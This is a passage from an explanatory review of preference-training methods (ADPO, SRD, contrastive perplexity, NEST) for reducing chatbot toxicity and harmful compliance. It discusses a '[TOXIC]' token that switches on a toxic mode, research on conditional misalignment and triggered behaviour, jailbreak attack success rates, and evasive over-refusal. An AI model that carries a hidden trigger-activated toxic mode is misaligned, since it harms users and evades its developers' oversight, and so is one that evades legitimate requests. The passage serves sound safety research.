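ADPO cut toxic replies from 13.3% to 1.2%, or from about 103 of the 772 to nine. The 1.2% is from the paper's table and contradicts the claim in its text that toxicity fell below 1%. Ordinary DPO reached 0.1% from its own starting model and 0.2% from the toxic-tuned one, so adding toxic replies to the loss did not make the chatbot safer than DPO. A difference of seven or eight replies is too small to show that ADPO is worse, but these results give no reason to choose it for lower toxicity.

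The argument for ADPO is that it gives better replies. More than half of the standard DPO chatbot's replies were evasive, often some version of "I don't know" or "I don't understand". In one of the paper's examples, a user who has just lost his job wants help burning down his boss's house. The DPO chatbot asks for a moment to understand the question, while the ADPO chatbot says it is sorry about the job, tells him not to resort to violence and suggests talking to a friend or relative.

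Comparing 56.0% with 33.9% overstates the effect of the new loss, because the two chatbots also started from different models. Starting DPO from the toxic-tuned model lowers its evasiveness from 56.0% to 41.5%, so the starting model accounts for about 14.5 points of the 22-point gap and the loss for 7.6. The split is similar in ordinary conversation, where the starting model accounts for 12.8 of the 21 points and the loss for 8.2.

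It's not clear why the toxic-tuned model was a better starting point. Kim and Lee suggest that unsafe dialogues give the model a richer understanding of context. But the toxic-tuned model was also trained on 8,000 more conversations than the other model, in the casual style of the test sets, which alone might have made it chattier. Training a third model on 8,000 *safe* conversations from the same collection would distinguish between these explanations.

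A further check would be to run ordinary DPO with the toxic reply in place of the rejected one. If that worked as well as ADPO, the second reference model would be unnecessary.

### Why DPO produced evasive replies

The model labeling the pairs was told to prefer replies that weren't evasive, so it probably didn't favor evasive ones. Kim and Lee's explanation is that when the difference between chosen and rejected replies is unclear, a vague reply is a safe way to earn a moderate reward. The toxic replies in ADPO give the model a clearer standard of what to avoid.

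The training curves suggest a more direct cause. The reported "KL divergence" on chosen replies was −2.0 for the best DPO model and 0.06 for the best ADPO model. A true KL divergence can't be negative, so the figure is presumably the average change in the log-probability of a chosen reply. If so, DPO cut the probability of a typical chosen reply to about a seventh of its original value, while ADPO left it almost unchanged.

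This would be a case of likelihood displacement. "I don't understand the question" fits almost any prompt, so it could easily have gained the lost probability. Kim and Lee did not test this, and they trained the two models with different settings. DPO worked best with β at 0.9 and two passes through the data, while ADPO ran for four passes with its smaller weights, so the difference between the curves may not be due to the loss alone.

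### How reliable the evasiveness scores are

GPT-4 agreed with human raters least on evasiveness, with an agreement score (F1) of 0.704, compared with 0.781 for toxicity and 0.843 for coherence. All three raters were graduate students in language processing, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their similar backgrounds may mean they share biases.

The definition is also awkward for harmful requests. GPT-4 had to mark a reply as evasive if it "avoids answering the question directly", which could include a good refusal to explain how to make drugs. Some of the evasive replies in the adversarial test may therefore be acceptable. The results on Blended Skill Talk are better evidence, because ordinary conversation gives a chatbot little to refuse. There, DPO raised evasiveness from 2.2% to 10.9% when it started from the toxic-tuned model, and ADPO raised it only to 2.7%.

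Kim and Lee trained each model only once because of the expense. Random variation in a sample of 772 replies would rarely produce the 7.6-point difference between DPO and ADPO, but a second training run could still give a different result. They describe ADPO as more stable than DPO, but one run of each is weak evidence for that.

### Making the chatbot worse first

The toxic stage also made the chatbot less safe. Afterward, 13.3% of its replies to adversarial conversations were toxic, nearly three times the rate after SFT without the toxic dialogues. The chatbot was supposed to give toxic replies only when the prompt contained the token, but the training evidently made its other replies more toxic too.

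Later experiments help explain how well a marker in the prompt can confine toxic behavior to prompts that contain it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a Qwen 2 model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit debating forum. They added a request for a mean or harassing reply to each training prompt and removed it for testing. Four of the five wordings led to less harassment than training without such a request and adding a safety instruction at test time. Strongly worded requests worked better than mild ones, and irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" worked less well.

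Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. Training the model to write insecure code also made it hostile on unrelated subjects. A system prompt describing a malicious assistant largely prevented the hostility from spreading, but a meaningless trigger string did not. A marker thus seems to work when the model already connects it with the behavior. "[TOXIC]" at least contains a relevant word, but a full sentence asking for an abusive reply might have kept more of the toxicity out of ordinary replies.

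The extra toxicity may have some benefit. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on varying amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove with less damage to general ability. They removed it with techniques such as adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote, so the finding may not carry over to preference training. In Kim and Lee's experiment, however, DPO brought the more toxic starting model down to almost the same toxicity as the other one.

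### The switch that remains

Kim and Lee warn that someone could exploit a model trained with the token, or trigger its toxic mode by accident, and they advise developers to monitor its outputs and restrict its use. Their warning is about the model after SFT, but ADPO may not remove the danger, because its loss lowers the probability of toxic replies only in conversations without the token. Kim and Lee report no test of the finished chatbot with the token present.

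A company hosting the chatbot could block the token in users' messages, but that may not be enough. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special "quarantine mode", marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with that token in the prompt. Without the token, 21% of its answers to similar questions were harmful, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same token but not the documents. When the prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" without using the token, the first model's rate rose to 51%.

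Later training on good behavior doesn't reliably close such a gap. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models could pass standard tests after further training on harmless data and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the earlier, harmful training. ADPO trains directly against toxic replies, which may work better. To find out, a tester would have to try the token itself, near-copies of it and plain requests for a toxic answer.

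The risk of misuse also varies between models. Wichers and colleagues' Reddit model was less harassing than its counterpart even when a prompt asked it to be mean. But their method made two of the six models they tested more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behavior.

A developer who releases the model's weights can't stop users from typing the command for toxic replies. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate harmful copy, so the released model never learns a toxic mode. The disadvantage is that the copy's answers may be less like the ones the released model would give.

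## Self-Reflective Detoxification: a toxic answer paired with the model's own rewrite

Kim and Lee's chosen and toxic replies came from separate attempts at the same prompt, so they could differ in length, tone and even subject. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses pairs that are more closely related. In its method, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), a model rewrites its own toxic sentences politely, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrites, without labels from humans or a second model.

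### Flagging and rewriting

SRD relies on a model being better at recognising toxic text than at avoiding writing it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, a large set of machine-written remarks about minority groups, many of them indirectly hostile. When asked to judge 10,000 of these remarks, the model missed none of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. But when it continued ToxiGen prompts, the Perspective API rated 39.5% of the results toxic.

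Older models were poor at identifying toxic text. In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked three models to pick out the toxic phrases in a text, and the best found only 13.1% of them. The researchers therefore trained a separate detector and used the Perspective API to choose the least toxic of several continuations as the good example. The newer models also had an easier task, because they only had to say whether a sentence was toxic, without finding the toxic phrase.

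Suppose the prompt is "Our neighbours never mow their lawn." SRD would work like this:

1. **Build a word list.** Beforehand, the model answers 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and marks the toxic expressions in its answers. The most frequent words go on a list, usually of 50. The top five for Llama 3.1 were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".
2. **Check each new word.** The model continues the prompt with "They are lazy". The last word is on the list, so generation pauses.
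3. **Check the meaning.** The same model answers yes or no to whether the text is toxic. Here it answers yes.
4. **Rewrite.** Another prompt asks for a respectful version that keeps the core meaning. The model writes "They may not have had time for it lately."
5. **Continue from the rewrite.** The model goes on with "I hate mowing too." The word "hate" triggers another check, but this time the answer is no, and the sentence stays.
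6. **Train.** "They are lazy" becomes the rejected response, the rewrite becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains the model on many such pairs.

With the word list, the model doesn't have to judge its text after every word. A needless entry only causes extra checks. Two of the lists, for example, included "not", because the model had marked whole phrases such as "not capable of being civilized". A list that is too short is a bigger problem. With five words, Llama 3.2 3B produced 514 pairs from 6,000 prompts, compared with 4,621 with 50 words, and the training removed less toxicity.

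### Results on ToxiGen

Zhang, Jiang and Zou trained four models on pairs from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts and tested them on 4,000 others. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox and DetoxLLM, two existing sets of toxic sentences with clean rewrites, written by crowdworkers for ParaDetox and by ChatGPT for DetoxLLM. The table shows the share of continuations that the Perspective API rated toxic.

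| Model | Before training | ParaDetox pairs | DetoxLLM pairs | SRD pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

SRD did best on every model, but the comparison favours it. On three of the four models, the ParaDetox training used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one tenth of SRD's. On the fourth, Llama 3 8B, both rival datasets had a slightly higher learning rate than SRD, which still did better by at least 6.5 points, so learning rate can't explain the whole advantage.

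The other problem is that only SRD trained on ToxiGen prompts, the kind used in the test. The comparison with CMD removes that advantage by giving both methods the same 6,000 prompts. Llama 3.2 3B's toxicity fell from 26.8% to 14.4% with CMD's data and to 11.4% with SRD's. SRD's three-point lead is modest, but SRD needed no outside detector.

SRD's effect was also much weaker on prompts from a different dataset than the one used for training. The version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on ToxiGen produced about three quarters fewer toxic continuations on ToxiGen, but only about a fifth fewer on ParaDetox (from 9.16% to 7.30%). After training, the most toxic continuation from each of the four models in the ToxiGen test still scored above 90% on the Perspective API.

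Zhang, Jiang and Zou measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity rose on three models, most sharply from 1.85 to 4.44 on Llama 3.1, and fell slightly on Llama 3.2. The researchers consider anything below 5 good quality. Repetitive text can also have very low perplexity, so the increases are hard to interpret without human ratings.

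The fine-tuning does not seem to have reduced general ability. MMLU scores rose on all four models, by between 0.1 and 4.3 points, and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose or fell by one point on the two models tested. Zhang, Jiang and Zou did not test whether the models had become evasive.

### Pairs that differ only in toxicity

DPO trains a model on which of two replies is better, without giving the reason. If the better replies in the training data are usually longer, the model can lower the loss by writing longer replies. If they are usually more formal or change the subject, it can lower the loss by doing that too.

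A pair that differs in a single word leaves little room for this. Suppose the two responses were "They are lazy" and "They are busy". The log-probability of each response is a sum over its words, and the terms for "They are" are identical, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one response from the other. The last word is all that remains:

$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{busy} \mid \text{They are}) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{lazy} \mid \text{They are}) = s_{\text{busy}} - s_{\text{lazy}}$$

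Here *s* is a word's logit, treating each word as one token. CRINGE makes the same comparison without DPO's reference model and β. However, its alternative word may be another insult, while a rewrite is meant to be harmless.

Experiments on general chat ability support the idea. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) paired answers from Llama 3 8B with versions that GPT-4 Turbo had slightly improved. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer from scratch. Both datasets had the same prompts and the same stronger writer, so the most likely reason is that the two answers in each revised pair were more alike.

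Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested looser pairs by training a small Llama 3.2 model on pairs in which the chosen answer always came from Google's Gemma 2 and the rejected one from a Mistral model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the model picked up features of Gemma's style, such as emojis. Pairs drawn from the model's own answers raised the rate to 22.8%. Similarly, *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, notes that its chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones, and that models trained on such pairs started writing longer answers.

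A pair of similar responses is useful only if they differ in what the model should learn. For reasoning problems, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) recommends a large gap in ability between the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. This is compatible with Huang and Goyal's approach, which looks for pairs that differ greatly in quality but little in wording. Toxicity suits this approach well because changing one word can turn an insult into an ordinary remark.

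SRD only partly achieves this closeness. It detects toxicity word by word but rewrites whole sentences. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, its pairs averaged 0.79, compared with 0.93 for ParaDetox. In the lawn example, the rejected response has three words and the chosen one has nine, so DPO could also reward length or cautious phrases such as "may not have". ParaDetox did not beat SRD despite its closer pairs, which suggests that closeness is not all that matters, although the differences in prompts and learning rates make this a poor test.

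The rewriting prompt adds another systematic difference by calling for positive language that focuses on "growth and potential rather than criticism". In one of its examples, a statement that an idea is dumb and won't work becomes a suggestion that it might need some refinement. The rewrite removes the claim that the idea will fail along with the insult. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to avoid criticism altogether. A set of fair but negative judgements, such as reviews of bad essays, would be a good test for this.

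### Contrastive perplexity: clean and toxic paraphrases

Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, also wanted close pairs, but they started from clean sentences and had a model make them toxic. An uncensored version of Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot, wrote several ordinary paraphrases of each sentence and several "very toxic" ones. Because the same model wrote both kinds, they should share more of its writing patterns than a spontaneous sentence and a careful rewrite do. However, Klein and Nabi used Vicuna's sentences to train Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral models, so the negative examples were not the trained models' own outputs.

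Their loss compares the perplexities of whole sentences. For a sentence *x* of *M* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\phi(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\log p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\right)$$

Dividing by *M* prevents a sentence from scoring worse merely because it is longer. Let *P* be the set of clean paraphrases, *N* the toxic ones, and *c* the average perplexity of the clean ones. The loss is

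$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}{\sum_{x \in P} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|} + \alpha \sum_{x \in N} e^{-|\phi(x)-c|}}$$

The constant α sets the weight of the toxic sentences. (The published version also multiplies every term by the constant 1/τ, which cancels.) The loss is low when the clean sentences have similar perplexities and the toxic sentences have perplexities far from those.

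For example, suppose α is 1, two clean paraphrases have perplexities of 10 and 12, and a toxic one has 13. The clean average *c* is 11, and the loss is 0.17. If training raises the toxic sentence's perplexity to 16, the loss falls to 0.01. But it would fall by the same amount if the perplexity dropped to 6, because the formula uses only the distance from *c*. So if a toxic sentence starts with a lower perplexity than the clean ones, the loss pushes its perplexity lower still, making the sentence more likely.

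This doesn't seem to have caused trouble on average. Before training, Mistral 7B had a perplexity of 3.03 on clean test sentences and 5.04 on toxic ones. After training, it had 3.59 and 7.94, so perplexity rose more on the toxic sentences, as intended.

Klein and Nabi tested the models on toxic prompts from a variant of ToxiGen and used a hate-speech classifier to score the continuations. Each result is an average of five runs.

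| Mistral 7B | Toxic continuations | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 0.48 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 0.40 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 0.32 |
| Clean sentences only | 65.1% | 0.77 |
| Toxic sentences only | 0.0% | 0.08 |

The last two rows show why the method needs both kinds of sentence. Training on clean sentences alone made the model more likely to repeat the toxic prompt. Training only against toxic sentences reduced its output to strings of single characters, which are never toxic but are useless.

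The advantage over DPO is less certain. DPO's toxicity varied by about three points between runs, as much as the gap between DPO and contrastive perplexity. Other models did less well than Mistral. Falcon 7B was still toxic in 36.6% of cases, down from 58.9%. Llama 2 7B fell from 76.9% to 11.4%, but its similarity to the prompt dropped from 0.84 to 0.24, and Klein and Nabi associate scores below 0.3 with degenerate text. Most of Mistral's scores on general ability benchmarks stayed within a point or two of the original, though its score on trivia questions dropped by three points.

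### What a model can't label

SRD can't teach a model to recognise a harm that it doesn't already recognise. A toxic sentence enters the training data only if it contains a listed word and the model classifies it as toxic. The same model supplies the list and the classification, so a prejudice that it treats as fact will probably pass both checks. For example, "People like that are happiest in simple jobs" contains nothing resembling the top five words, so the model would never check it.

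Zhang, Jiang and Zou acknowledge that SRD depends on the model's ability to detect toxicity, and they chose models that did this well on ToxiGen statements. But that ability may not extend to other text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.93 on ToxiGen but only 0.69 on ImplicitHate, a collection of human-written tweets that includes veiled hate speech. After SRD training, it scored 0.71 there. A model this unreliable would miss many veiled insults in its own output and might rewrite harmless sentences too.

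An outside classifier, such as the one CRINGE uses, also has blind spots, but they may differ from the model's. A developer could have people read a random sample of the sentences that SRD didn't flag, which would at least show how much the model misses.

### When the whole answer is harmful

SRD is a poor fit for requests for harmful help, which Zhang, Jiang and Zou did not test. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and the model replies, "Slide a thin screwdriver behind the latch and push." None of these words is offensive, so a list built from insults wouldn't trigger a check. Even if it did, the rewriting prompt requires the model to keep the core meaning, so the model would probably produce more polite instructions for breaking in.

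A developer could replace the word list with a check of the complete answer and ask for a refusal instead of a rewrite, but the two answers in each pair would then no longer be similar. A refusal and a set of instructions differ in length, style and content, usually from the first word. DPO could reach a low loss by making the model more likely to open with "Sorry", without much changing how it continues a harmful answer it has already started.

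## Where the training pairs should come from: a comparison across six models

The two responses in a pair tend to differ more when they come from different sources. To test how much the source matters, Wang and colleagues trained six models with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only how they obtained the chosen and rejected responses. The models were safest when both responses were their own and a reward model had picked the better one. They were least safe when their own response was automatically the rejected one. In those cases, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or an existing dataset of model-written pairs in which people had picked the better response.

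### Seven ways to build a pair

The models had seven or eight billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Before DPO, each model went through SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts and replies with human preference labels. The 10,000 DPO prompts came from the same dataset.

In four of the methods, human annotators or a reward model compared the candidate replies. In the other three, each reply's label depended only on its source. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

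| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own replies | Worst of the same replies | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |
| Best reply from eleven models | Worst of the same replies | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Reply that people preferred | Reply that people rejected | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
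| Best reply from six models | Worst of the same replies | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| A larger open model's reply | The model's own reply | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o's reply | The model's own reply | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Reply that people preferred | The model's own reply | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |

The pool of six contains the models in the experiment, including the one being trained. The pool of eleven adds GPT-4o and four larger open models.

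The source of the pairs mattered much less for general ability. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 10,000 general-purpose prompts, and each model's average score on five ability tests varied by at most two points between methods.

### Penalising replies that may have been safe

The third and last rows of the table both use the reply that people preferred in the original dataset as the chosen response, and differ only in the rejected response. Replacing the dataset's rejected reply with the model's own raised the ASR from 27% to 64% for Llama 3.1 and from 22% to 51% for Llama 2. For the other four models, the ASR rose by 27 to 34 points.

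Many of the models' own replies may not have been bad, which would weaken what looks like strong evidence against training a model on its own bad replies. Wang and colleagues don't describe checking that a model's reply was harmful before using it as the rejected response. The models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they probably answered some of the prompts safely. If a model replied safely to 6,000 of the 10,000 prompts, 6,000 pairs would train it to make a safe reply less likely, and only 4,000 would penalise a harmful one.

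The chosen response could also be worse than the model's own. Annotators preferred it to the other response in the dataset, but they never compared it with the model's. If the model refused a request and the chosen response partly complied, DPO would train the model toward compliance.

The same problem affects the pairs that use GPT-4o or a larger model. In all six models, each of the four methods that compared the replies had a lower ASR than any of the three that did not. The average ASR across models was 14% to 28% for the methods that compared the replies and 54% to 57% for the others. Not comparing the replies could therefore explain much of the harm that Wang and colleagues attribute to mixing sources.

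They describe a variant that would help settle this, in which a reward model picks the better of GPT-4o's reply and the model's own, but their full table of safety results does not include it. They also don't report the ASR before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to improve them.

The source of the replies still seems to matter among the methods that used a reward model. The average ASR was 14% with the model's own replies, 22% with the pool of eleven and 28% with the pool of six. This fits the argument that a model learns most from its own errors, since the worst reply in a shared pool often comes from another model. But adding GPT-4o and the larger models to the pool of six lowered the ASR for four of the six models. Replies from stronger models therefore don't seem harmful in themselves, at least when a reward model checks which reply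 is better.

### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. When GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the model writes every rejected one, the model can lower the DPO loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning which replies are safe.

This could easily happen under DPO. With β at 0.1, the value in these experiments, the loss falls to 0.01 once Δ<sub>w</sub> − Δ<sub>l</sub> reaches 46. For two responses of 100 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the chosen response 26% more likely and each token of the rejected one 21% less likely. The pair's weight in training has then dropped from 1/2 to about 1/100, so it has little influence left, even if the model has learned nothing about safety.

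The training curves fit this explanation. The loss dropped to almost zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's replies were the chosen responses, but it stayed fairly high and fell slowly when both the chosen and rejected responses were the model's own.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's replies from the model's own almost perfectly, but when both replies came from the model, the scores for chosen and rejected replies overlapped. Across all six models and seven kinds of pairs, the ASR was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard to separate. It was high for very easy pairs. It was also higher for very hard pairs than for the middle range, perhaps because the two replies hardly differed in safety or had inconsistent labels.

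*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sampled replies to 3,000 new prompts from a Mixtral model that had learned to reason about safety policies before answering. The chosen and rejected reasoning in the resulting pairs often differed too little to teach the model much. Training on a pair of near-identical refusals can even make the model less likely to refuse.

These results support using pairs that differ mainly in safety, but they don't show that style caused the high ASR. The pairs with GPT-4o's replies were easy to separate, but nobody had checked that their rejected responses were harmful. Either problem could explain the high ASR, and the classifier test doesn't distinguish between them.

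A low loss is also a poor sign of success when a model writes both responses in each training pair. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes DPO on pairs the model had generated itself. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly, but the text it wrote had not changed, even for prompts from the training set. The report attributes this to the small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply.

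### Three controls that didn't help

To find out which superficial difference was to blame, Wang and colleagues altered the pairs that set human-preferred replies against the model's own. They tested three possibilities:

- **Length.** The model's replies to the safety prompts were much longer than the human-preferred ones. Matching the average lengths changed the ASR only from 51% to 49%.
- **Format.** Some of the model's replies contained stray markers, speaker labels or list symbols. Removing these from the data raised the ASR to 60%.
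- **Relevance.** GPT-4 graded how closely each reply addressed its prompt. Keeping only pairs with equal grades gave an ASR of 53%.

With 100 test prompts, two-point changes could easily be due to chance, and even the nine-point rise could be. Wang and colleagues conclude that less obvious differences must be involved.

A more useful control would have been to remove the pairs in which the model's own reply was already safe. If the ASR then fell to about the level reached with the original human-labeled pairs, the missing check would be the main cause. If it stayed near 51%, the case for a stylistic shortcut would be much stronger.

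### How strong the evidence is

With 100 prompts, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, so the test can reliably detect only large effects. The rise from 27% to 64% for Llama 3.1 is too large to be chance, and every other model shows a similar rise. The advantage of the model's own pairs over the human-labeled ones is less certain for any single model. For Llama 3.1, the ASRs are 16% and 27%, and for Mistral v0.1 the difference is only three replies. The advantage appears in all six models, though they all answered the same 100 requests. Wang and colleagues report the same overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from an Anthropic dataset.

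GPT-4o's grades are another weakness. In one printed example, the prompt asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and three models' answers received the highest harm grade although none contained a script. One answer mostly listed features that such a script "should" have. The ASR in this experiment therefore measures willingness to go along with a request better than usable help.

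Wang and colleagues also used a cruder measure, searching for refusal phrases, which ranks the methods differently. On this measure, the pool of eleven models gave the lowest ASR for five of the six models and tied with the model's own pairs for Llama 3.1. For Mistral v0.3, the phrase search gave an ASR of 68% with the model's own pairs and 12% with the pool of eleven, while GPT-4o gave 3% and 5%.

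Differences in wording probably explain part of the disagreement. In the example about the script, Llama 2 trained on its own pairs begins its refusal with "This instruction is not appropriate for this platform." After training on the pool of eleven, it begins with "Sorry", which a phrase search detects more easily. GPT-4o's judgement is more believable here, but a sample of human ratings would have been a useful check.

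The experiment also doesn't measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues report five ability tests for the models trained on general-purpose prompts, but no measure of usefulness for those trained on safety prompts. The safest models may simply have refused more often, including when they should have helped.

### Choosing among the model's safe replies

When a model supplies both responses in a training pair, the developer still has to decide which of its safe replies to reward. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue against rewarding short stock refusals. They found that half of one Llama 3 model's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They think a model learns such a narrow habit easily, but later training can easily overwrite it.

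Their method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), samples 50 replies to each prompt from the model in training. One scoring model gives each reply *y<sub>i</sub>* a helpfulness score, *r*, and another gives it a harm score, *c*, which is negative for a harmless reply. NEST chooses

$$y_w = \underset{y_i:\; c(y_i) < \tau}{\arg\min}\; r(y_i)\,c(y_i)$$

The threshold τ is slightly above zero. Suppose a short refusal scores 0.5 for helpfulness and −2 for harm, while a reply that explains the danger and suggests an alternative scores 2 and −1.5. Multiplying each reply's two scores gives −1 for the refusal and −3 for the explanation, so NEST chooses the explanation, even though the refusal has the better harm score.

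The rejected response is the most harmful of the 50 replies. If none is harmful, NEST usually rejects an unhelpful one. NEST can therefore penalise a safe reply, but only after comparing it with a better one from the same model.

Zhang and colleagues compared NEST with DPO on the human-labeled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions to see how much of the safety training would last. The table shows the share of replies to harmful AdvBench requests that a judge model rated harmful, averaged over three runs.

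| Model | Human-labeled pairs, after DPO | NEST, after DPO | Human-labeled pairs, after further training | NEST, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca 7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

NEST helped Alpaca and Vicuna, but Mistral was almost perfectly safe with either kind of pair. After further training, NEST's advantage was only two to four points, and Mistral and Vicuna had lost most of their safety gains with both methods. Immediately after DPO, NEST also slightly reduced word overlap with reference answers, by up to two points on one measure.

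The preference for informative replies may not be what helped. In a separate comparison on Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues kept the same 50 replies per prompt and changed only the rule for choosing a safe one:

| Chosen response | Harmful replies after DPO | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| NEST's rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Random safe reply | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Safe reply with the lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |
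| Safe reply with the highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |

A random safe reply did about as well as NEST's choice. The clearest difference is between the replies to which the model assigned the highest and lowest probability, which supports choosing responses close to what the model would normally write. These figures can't be compared with the main results, where the harmful rate for Alpaca with NEST was 58.1% instead of 13.3%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

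The evidence against fixed refusals is stronger in the paper's SFT experiments. When Mistral learned fixed refusals, 23.9% of its replies were harmful, rising to 86.5% after further training. When it learned explanatory refusals written by an instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the figures were 10.5% and 70.1%. For Llama 3, explanatory refusals caused about as much over-refusal as fixed ones (9.6% compared with 9.2%) but slightly more replies with highly specific harmful detail (5.2% compared with 4.0%), so an explanatory refusal isn't automatically safer than a fixed one.

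NEST can't use a prompt if none of the 50 replies is safe enough. This excluded 34% of the prompts for Alpaca and about 11.5% for Mistral and Vicuna. The model most needs training on these prompts, but to include them a developer would have to draw many more samples or get a safe reply from another source.

### What developers report about rejected responses

Some model developers now describe where their rejected responses come from, and their practices vary. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a method similar to Wang and colleagues' best one. For each safety prompt, the developers sampled four responses from the model after SFT, and a judge model graded them from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected response. The developers kept a pair only if the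 chosen response scored at least 4, the scores differed by at least one point, and neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

These filters address unreliable labels and differences in length, but they still allow a reply that scores 4 to be the rejected response when another scores 5. A maximum score for rejected responses would prevent training from penalising replies that the judge considered safe.

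Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a comparison of two sources for the chosen response at the Chinese video company Bilibili. The rejected response was always the model's own reply. In one version, a person wrote a refusal as the chosen response. In the other, the model wrote the refusal after a system prompt told it to refuse. The developers adopted the second version because human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. They attribute these problems to the human refusals' high perplexity for the model, but they give no figures for the comparison.

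NVIDIA used rejected responses from other models. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), five open models wrote the replies to its safety prompts. For harmful requests, the developers got unsafe replies by using jailbreaks, or by asking directly and keeping the replies that a safety classifier flagged. For harmless requests, they told the models to refuse and used the refusals as rejected responses to discourage over-refusal.

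These pairs trained a reward model, which scored Nemotron's replies during reinforcement learning, so Nemotron itself still learned from its own replies. Using several writers makes more sense for a reward model, because it has to recognise unsafe replies in many styles.

Other developers discard unsafe replies at the SFT stage. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a judge model that removes examples with unsafe answers before SFT, and reinforcement learning follows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar filter, which removes answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Developers who run such a filter could, with little extra work, keep the rejected answers and pair them with the accepted answers to the same prompts.

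## Likelihood displacement: when preference training made models refuse less

Wang and colleagues got their safest models by pairing a model's own replies and training it to prefer the better one. Razin and colleagues used a similar method solely to make two models refuse harmful requests, but both models ended up refusing less. In most of the training pairs, both replies were already refusals. DPO made both refusals less likely, and much of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

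### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

The two models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had some safety training. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing refusals, and used about 370 of them (85%) for training. Each model wrote two replies to each request, and a judge model labeled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it was marked as preferred; otherwise, a reward model picked the better reply. The researchers then trained each model on its pairs for one pass with ordinary DPO.

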